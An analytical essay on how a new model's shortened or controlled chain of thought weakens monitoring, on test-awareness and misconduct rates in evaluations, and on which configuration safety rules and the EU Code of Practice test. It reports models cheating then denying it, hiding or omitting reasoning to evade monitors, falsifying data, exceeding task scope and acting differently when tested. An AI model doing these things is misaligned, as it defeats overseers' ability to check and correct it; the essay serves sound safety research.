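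Most of the overall gap arises because Astra writes shorter chains that often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also leaves the chain empty or nearly empty more often than Sol does, which lowers the score. In the invented example above, suppose 30% of the chains had been empty and the monitor never flagged an empty chain. The true positive rate would fall to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the true negative rate would rise to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.93 because the monitor would raise no false alarms on the empty chains. The score would drop from 0.72 to 0.52, even though the monitor is just as accurate on the remaining chains.

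Comparing the models at equal chain length helps explain the decline, but it doesn't show how much evidence a monitor will have in practice, because users choose an effort level rather than a length. At medium effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test. The comparison at equal effort is therefore a better guide to how well monitoring will work for ordinary users, and it is less favourable to Astra.

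In three of the tests, most of the gap closed when the chains of thought were long and of similar length. The gap remained in two others, one on health questions with a patient's opinion added and one on destructive actions. In both, OpenAI's change shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought seemed independent of that change. Longer chains don't help a monitor much if they omit what influenced the answer.

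In a test with impossible programming tasks, Sol tended to state that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as routine code cleanup. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. UK AISI, which tested Astra before release, found its reasoning more compressed than Sol's and more likely to contain phrases with no clear meaning, but could generally follow the argument.

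Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this gain was a real improvement, because on two tests Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. On some other tests, the gain reflects the monitor's errors in judging Sol. On one of these, Sol's lower score came mostly from two cases the monitor missed.

The full-context view matters most for everyday use because OpenAI's own system monitors both Astra's reasoning and its actions. In this view, Astra scored significantly lower than Sol at most output lengths, so the improvement in actions-only monitoring did not make up for the weaker chain of thought.

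### Choosing how much evidence to leave

When a model adjusts how much it reasons at each step, as the recent Claude models do, it also changes how much evidence a monitor has. If the model writes no reasoning at a step, even a full-context monitor has only the actions for that step.

The average chain length can hide the problem. Suppose that 30% of chains are still empty overall, as in the invented example, but all the empty ones belong to runs where the hint changed the answer. The chain is then empty in 60% of those runs and in none of the others. The true positive rate is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, the true negative rate stays at 0.9, and the score is 0.29 instead of 0.52. Similarly, the overall split between models in GPT-5's router could not show which requests went to each model.

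Real models sometimes write the least reasoning for the steps that matter most for monitoring. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a UK AISI study that tested five leading models in 475 runs each. All five cheated by breaking the rules of a task or going outside its bounds. Some wrote almost no reasoning for the step that UK AISI flagged. When models did consider whether an action counted as cheating, they sometimes went ahead anyway. When asked afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

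OpenAI found that mentioning a chain-of-thought monitor in the prompt could make Astra shorten its reasoning during misconduct. In tests where the models were told to avoid monitors, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, particularly against monitors that read only the chain of thought.

Developers could require more written reasoning, but this would cost money. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that serves millions of requests has a reason to prefer the stronger model.

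Outside testers usually receive summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text. During UK AISI's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. If the same happens in ordinary use, a tester can't assume that a missing summary means the model did no reasoning. A log of reasoning tokens for each step would help testers tell whether the model reasoned at a step that has no summary.

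### How much Astra can do without writing

A short chain of thought would matter less if models could do little without written reasoning. UK AISI measured how much they can do without it by giving them mathematics competition problems that they had to answer immediately. It reported the results as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person takes to solve problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving.

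Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, about 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warns that the estimate may be too high because of contamination. If Astra's training data included some of the problems or their solutions, the model could have remembered answers instead of working them out. The Institute also had limited time to test. Problems that no model could have seen would give a better estimate.

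OpenAI also found that the range of tasks Astra can do with reasoning prevented had greatly expanded, which contamination would not explain. The 30.9-minute time horizon suggests how much Astra might accomplish on a step where it writes no reasoning, though OpenAI has no current plans to offer users a setting that prevents reasoning altogether. The figure is for mathematics, so it may be a poor guide to how well Astra can plan a long task with tools without writing down its reasoning. UK AISI tried to test monitorability on tasks of that kind but did not complete the tests.

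Astra also has more control over what it writes when it does reason. OpenAI measures this by giving models ordinary test questions with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In UK AISI's separate test, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

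This is a recent change. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* covered a March 2026 OpenAI study that found scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models from several companies. Those scores don't use the same range of chain lengths, so they can be compared with Astra's only in general terms.

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra is told to name the official who had a certain nickname while thinking about anything else. Its chain of thought describes sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and its answer is correct. The question requires memory more than reasoning, so the example doesn't show that Astra can hide a long argument. But a monitor reading the chain of thought would get no information about how Astra reached its answer.

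Greater control over its reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a model will deceive anyone. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's later research included tests in which models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Such control is a warning sign, but tests with an actual monitor give better evidence of whether a model can evade one.

### Recurrent depth

A change in how the model computes might explain reasoning without text. An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers (the internal activations) and passes the result to the next. After the last layer, the model chooses a token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

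That limits how long a calculation can continue without appearing in text. Later tokens can use activations from earlier ones, but that information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To continue a calculation past the last layer, the model has to write text and read it back in as input.

Recurrent depth relaxes this limit. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, gives a short description: the model takes an intermediate output and loops it back through the network several times before producing a token. In more detail, the process goes like this:

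1. The first layers convert the text so far into activations.
2. A block of middle layers transforms them.
3. The result goes back into the same block, which transforms it again.
4. After a number of repetitions, the last layers turn the activations into probabilities for the next token.
5. The model chooses one token, the only part of this work that appears as text.

Suppose that a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 40 four times. Each token then passes through $20 + 4 \times 40 = 180$ layers of computation, although the model has no additional weights. If a calculation needs $S$ steps in a row and each token allows $D$ of them, the model has to write at least

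$$n = \frac{S}{D}$$

tokens. For a calculation of 1,800 steps, that means 30 tokens in the ordinary model and 10 in the looped one. Real models don't use every layer for one neat step, so this only illustrates why looping can reduce the need for written reasoning.

A developer could still try to read the intermediate activations, and OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading text. The probes that predicted Qwen3's refusals before it started reasoning did something similar, but predicting one yes-or-no outcome is much easier than recovering a plan.

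### Did the architecture cause the decline?

The week Astra launched, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that improved performance and might have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputed this account, according to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, a Romanian article that draws on reporting by Axios. The company accepted that Astra writes down its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said it had not aimed for this. Astra reportedly uses a small amount of recurrent depth.

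OpenAI says the architecture did not cause the decline in monitorability, but it makes a narrower denial in the system card. There it says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the difference in control over the chain of thought. It does not say the same about Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought. The company is also fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chains by grading them in training.

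One would expect recurrent depth to matter most for that ability. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a November study by OpenAI researchers, reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. So does lower perplexity in the base model, which means that the model predicts ordinary text better. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and data written by other models can increase control over the chain of thought.

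The November findings and the denial in the system card are compatible because they concern different properties. But OpenAI had also found that the increase in control was correlated with the increase in what Astra can do without reasoning in text. If the architecture increased that ability, it could have indirectly affected control, though the correlation alone can't show whether it did.

Critics have one concern about Astra and another about the models that follow it. Unless contamination inflated the figure, the jump in the time horizon is large enough to doubt that general progress explains all of it. Control over the chain of thought also increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which OpenAI says did not happen in the same way with earlier models. Something in the training or the model had evidently changed, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra.

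The second concern is that other companies will copy the technique or take it much further. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warned a week after the launch that opaque recurrence could rapidly make chains of thought much harder to monitor. Even if Astra's looping did little harm, a later model with many more repetitions might need hardly any text. Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that chain-of-thought monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters, and that OpenAI seems to have no plan to fix this.

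The two sides agree on a lot. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were also co-authors. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI is gradually becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring.

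The best evidence would come from training two models with the same data and methods, one with recurrent depth and one without. Testers could then compare their g-mean² scores, their control over the chain of thought, and their time horizons without written reasoning. If the looped model did worse on monitorability, testers would need to check whether looping caused this directly or by making the model more capable. They could compare it with a somewhat larger ordinary model of equal ability.

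Training a second Astra would be expensive, but OpenAI could run tests on smaller models or use existing ones. It could plot time horizon against perplexity for its models without recurrence and see where Astra falls. If Astra lies on the same trend, better prediction probably explains the gain. If it lies well above the trend, that would suggest that the architecture or another part of the training contributed. OpenAI could also run Astra with fewer repetitions, although a model might work badly with fewer repetitions just because it was trained to use a certain number.

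Redwood Research wants companies to publish regular, externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Outside verification matters because normally only the developer can inspect the architecture, and the developer has a commercial interest in what is reported.

What developers can do about the problem depends on its cause. They could limit recurrent depth if it is responsible. But if the decline comes mainly from models getting better at everything, avoiding one architecture would only delay it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected in May. This suggests that the problem extends beyond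 Astra, but it doesn't show what is causing it.

### Better conduct than Sol on most tests

Astra did better than Sol on nearly all the tests of conduct that OpenAI reports. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model did something wrong. The last two rows come from tests by Apollo Research (which evaluates models for deception) and UK AISI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
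| Tried to get round a second model's refusal of a command | 5 | 0 |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4 | 0 |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52 | 0 |
| Unintended outcome in workplace software, no confirmation policy | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Unintended outcome in workplace software, with the policy | 8.0 | 3.0 |
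| Falsified data in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36 | 0.17 |
| Completed a simulated attack outside the task's scope (UK AISI) | 6.3 | 29.2 |

The first three tests ran at maximum effort, so they may not predict behaviour at the lower levels that many people use. OpenAI built the first two after it had finished training Astra, so the model is unlikely to have learned to pass them. OpenAI also chose unusually difficult tasks for the third test and repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke bad behaviour, so the high rates for Sol are not estimates of how it behaves in ordinary use.

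The workplace results depend heavily on whether the model is given the confirmation policy, which tells it when to stop and ask for approval. The gap between the models is 15.4 percentage points without the policy and 5.0 points with it. Users get the policy by default, so the smaller gap is a better guide to what changed for them, and it is still a clear improvement.

UK AISI's result points the other way. The Institute placed models in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, though no real systems were involved. The instructions made a large difference. In one comparison, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of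 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The chain of thought also remained useful in this case, because a monitor could have used it to anticipate the issue. In a sample of runs likely to produce the behaviour, Astra always considered the scope of the task in its reasoning, but often exceeded that scope anyway.

OpenAI's most realistic test used 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given Codex, its programming tool. Astra and Sol each continued the same conversations with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without approval, and Sol received 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

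OpenAI identified this misconduct by judging the chain of thought, so a decline in monitorability could make Astra look better than it is. Let $r_A$ and $r_S$ be the shares of serious misconduct that the monitor catches in Astra and Sol. Ignoring false alarms, the ratio of their true rates is

$$\frac{34 / r_A}{73 / r_S} = 0.47 \times \frac{r_S}{r_A}$$

The two models would be equally bad if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misconduct as of Sol's, such as 42% of Astra's and 90% of Sol's. A drop that large seems unlikely, especially since the tests based on actions also favour Astra. But a smaller drop is quite possible, and would mean the true improvement was less than 53%.

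### When a model suspects a test

Better conduct in tests is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, the possibility of being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Apollo Research found much higher rates in its own staged scenarios: 41.1% for Astra at xhigh effort, 50.6% at max, and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at xhigh. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it observed were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

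To see why this could matter, let $a$ be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, and let $f_s$ and $f_n$ be its failure rates with and without that suspicion. The test measures

$$f_{\text{test}} = a f_s + (1-a) f_n$$

In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it fails 5% of the time when it suspects nothing (an invented figure), and $a = 0.506$, the rate for Astra at max effort in Apollo Research's scenarios, the measured failure rate would be only about 2.5%.

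The evidence doesn't support assuming the worst case. When OpenAI removed the runs in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may take risks that it thinks have no real consequences. Astra often considered that UK AISI's cybersecurity environment might be simulated, and the Institute has not yet established whether this made the model more willing to attack. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* describes a recent OpenAI study of models that reasoned more about how they would be graded or monitored. In that study, these models obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

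Measured rates of suspicion may be too low, because researchers generally detect suspicion by reading the chain of thought. If a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs and writes this down in a fraction $v$ of those runs, the observed rate is only $av$. A model that writes less could therefore appear less suspicious without being so. Removing the runs that mention a test also leaves any unwritten suspicion in the data. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Astra mentioned tests more often than Sol despite its shorter chains, so the increase in suspicion is probably real.

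A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, quoted by Mowshowitz, it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. It behaved similarly on most tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

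## Which version of a system the safety rules apply to

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated one of the models inside it, gpt-5-thinking, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The label comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on AI risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The policy sets capability thresholds, which describe things a model could do, or help someone do, that would meaningfully raise the risk of such harm. If a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place.

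In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing the model. The next threshold, Critical, covers a model that could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

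OpenAI classified gpt-5-thinking as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice enough to meet that threshold. OpenAI's summary of the system card gives no classification for gpt-5-main, the fast model. OpenAI probably considered gpt-5-main to be below the threshold, in which case only gpt-5-thinking needed the High safeguards.

The product as a whole can't be below a threshold that one of its parts has reached. Let $A$ be the set of configurations that a person can get access to, $C(c)$ the capability of the system in configuration $c$, and $T$ the threshold. The product reaches the threshold if

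$$\max_{c \in A} C(c) \ge T$$

This formula does not include the share of requests that the router sends to each model. Suppose the thinking model scores 70 on a weapons test, the fast model scores 30, and the threshold is 60. If 7% of requests go to the thinking model, the average score is 32.8, which is below the threshold, but someone who wants the thinking model can select it from the menu. Even a person who had to rely on the router would have a probability of $1 - 0.93^{20}$, or about 77%, of reaching it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

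OpenAI therefore had to protect every route to gpt-5-thinking, including the API, and make sure the fast model stayed below the threshold as it changed. Updates such as GPT-5.1 Instant's new ability to reason before answering could make an earlier result out of date.

The stakes have risen since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) applies the High label in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach Critical in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same weights can score nearly three times as high at one effort level as at another, so a test at the wrong level could lead to the wrong decision.

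### What the EU Code asks developers to test

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers can sign. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The chapter applies to models rather than finished products, but signatories recognise that they should also consider the architecture of the surrounding system, the software the model may work with, and the computing resources available when it answers.

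The Code's definition of "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. If gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main count as two versions of one model, the definition covers both. A developer could argue that they are two models because they have separate weights. Even then, the developer may write one report for both if the risks of one can't be understood without considering the other.

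When eliciting a model's capabilities, signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating the model and to prevent it from deliberately underperforming. The Code's examples include changing the amount of computation used to answer, as well as tools, prompts and further training, but it does not specify an effort level. Testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, which includes changing the effort level, so testing only at the default level would be hard to defend.

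Testers must also test the model as it is expected to be used, for instance with the tools and surrounding software that products built on it will have. The Code does not require them to measure how often a router chooses each model or how often an adaptive model reasons. Signatories could still learn this after release, because they have to monitor their models inside the products they run themselves.

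Signatories must report how scores compare across versions and test settings. They must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full ability. For a product like Fable 5, this would show how much of its safety depends on the classifiers.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with what eight developers reported about their tests. It found some reports of flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts per question in weapons tests. The comparison has a single column for GPT-5, so it doesn't distinguish between GPT-5's models.

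### Which changes require a new assessment

Under the Code, a signatory must reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give examples of such grounds, including further training, new tools, more computation when answering, or a material change in how people use the model. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately must finish the reassessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, and can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

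The list does not mention routers, default effort levels or fallback rules, so a developer has to judge each by its effect. A retrained router changes how often people use each model, but not which models they can use. If the developer has already tested every model at full strength, the risk of weapons misuse should stay about the same. Harmful manipulation, which is also on the Code's list of risks, depends more on how many people a model reaches. The jump in free users' use of reasoning models under GPT-5's router could well count as a material change in use, though the Code gives no figure for what is material.

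Raising the default effort level fits the Code's wording more closely, because the model then uses more computation when it answers. But if the developer has already tested the higher levels, the new default does not raise the model's maximum capability. Adding a level above the old maximum could raise it, so the case for a new assessment would be much stronger.

The examples do not include reducing a model's computation, although this can change how often the model refuses requests. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning in January 2026, the Code would have required a new assessment only if the change undermined the case for the model's safety. OpenAI shortened reasoning at the "Extended" setting by accident, so the rule about testing deliberate changes before release would not have applied to that change.

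Under the Code, a new fallback rule creates a new version of the model because the safeguards differ. Whether that version needs a new assessment depends on how heavily the safety case relies on those safeguards. Anthropic's safety case for Fable 5 relied on them heavily, so loosening a classifier would probably require a new assessment. Switching to a stronger fallback model might also require one, because that model would give more help to everyone whose requests the classifiers divert. The stricter classifier that Anthropic added in July 2026 probably would not require one, though it also sent more work to Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack with prompt injections.

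### What the law requires now

The Code is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are part of the EU's AI Act. They began to apply in 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

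According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, and Meta has not. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signing gives them a way to demonstrate compliance, but it isn't conclusive proof.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This should cover ChatGPT with its router and Anthropic's apps with their fallback rules. Separate rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*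 (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Some of the requests covered safety, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

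### The companies' own policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific than the Code about which configuration to test. OpenAI tests with the highest-capability settings, the best available surrounding software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it should also test what further training could bring out. The aim is to approximate what a real attacker could get from the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

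The policy applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks aren't covered by OpenAI's existing safeguards report. These include every new frontier model, significant new features, and updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. A retrained router or a higher default effort level would rarely qualify, since OpenAI should already have tested the strongest setting. A new maximum effort level might qualify if it could raise a model from High to Critical. A new fallback rule would qualify if it made the existing safeguards report inapplicable.

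OpenAI's policy differs most from the Code in how it treats changes in use. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, whereas the Code includes harmful manipulation among its main risks. Routing many more people to a more persuasive model could therefore require a new assessment under the Code but not under OpenAI's policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

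Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was also organised around thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it matched capability levels with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and described it as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026).

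Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. One of its main sections sets rules for the scope, timing and external review of Risk Reports, and an appendix contains notes on the AI Safety Levels. Given this structure, the effect of a new default effort level is probably more a matter for a Risk Report than for a change of safety level. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of these reports since April.

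In practice, the two companies test for dangerous capabilities in similar ways, since Anthropic has also relied on a model's highest scores and on versions without the usual refusals.

### A government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Governments also have to choose a configuration. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model with adjustable reasoning. The column headings in CAISI's (2026) results table give each model's reasoning level: "max" for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

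CAISI ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks, some of which it keeps private so that models can't have been trained on the answers.

On a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, though CAISI estimated the DeepSeek figure from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also limited each task to a million tokens, weighted by type. The limit makes the comparison fairer, but it can lower the score of a model that reasons at great length, so a score at "max" may not be the highest the model could reach.

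CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured only capability. It shows roughly what an attacker could get from the model at its strongest setting, but not how often the model refuses harmful requests at any setting. CAISI also compared costs at high reasoning settings, so the comparison could differ for a customer who uses less reasoning.

### The strongest configuration or the one people use

The argument for testing the strongest configuration is that it shows the most harm the system could do. A single attacker with the right help could kill many people, so the average user's experience is a poor guide to this risk. The result also remains valid when a developer retrains a router or changes a default, as long as nobody gains access to a stronger configuration.

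The limit's reliability depends on how well testers search for the strongest configuration, and many failures are more common in weaker ones. With GPT-5 in August 2025, jailbreak tests run only on the more capable Thinking model would have missed most of the problem. Capability tests also don't measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate users, such as the biologists whose harmless questions Fable 5 blocked.

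Testing the deployed system captures those drawbacks, along with the effects of default settings and safeguards. OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would break its policies in ordinary use partly reflects deployment, because it draws on real conversations. But OpenAI measured the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, and expected the true rates to be lower.

Tests of ordinary use are weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose that a developer checks $n$ conversations and finds no case of serious help with a weapon. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as

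$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a test of a million conversations, the upper limit is 3 in a million. A service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 300 such cases daily without contradicting the test. The result also goes out of date whenever the mix of configurations changes, and it misses abilities that safeguards normally hide, such as Fable 5's skill at hacking.

As with Fable 5, the better version to evaluate depends on the decision. The strongest configuration is better for checking a weapons threshold, while the system as people use it is better for estimating how often ChatGPT mishandles conversations about self-harm.

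CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines the two approaches for another Chinese open-weight model. For the capability tests, CAISI had the developers of the US models turn off system-level safeguards, such as classifiers. For the safeguard tests, it used the configurations available to the public. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of building software exploits, well below GPT-5.5's 40.7%, but it refused none of the ten exploit tasks in the safeguard test. It did refuse most questions with an openly malicious purpose.

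Even the capability tests did not use the strongest possible configuration, because CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place. The prompt format also mattered, since scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without the one Z.ai recommended. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with maximum thinking, which is sensible for measuring capability. But a customer who reduces the thinking to save money may get a model that refuses more or less often than the one CAISI tested.
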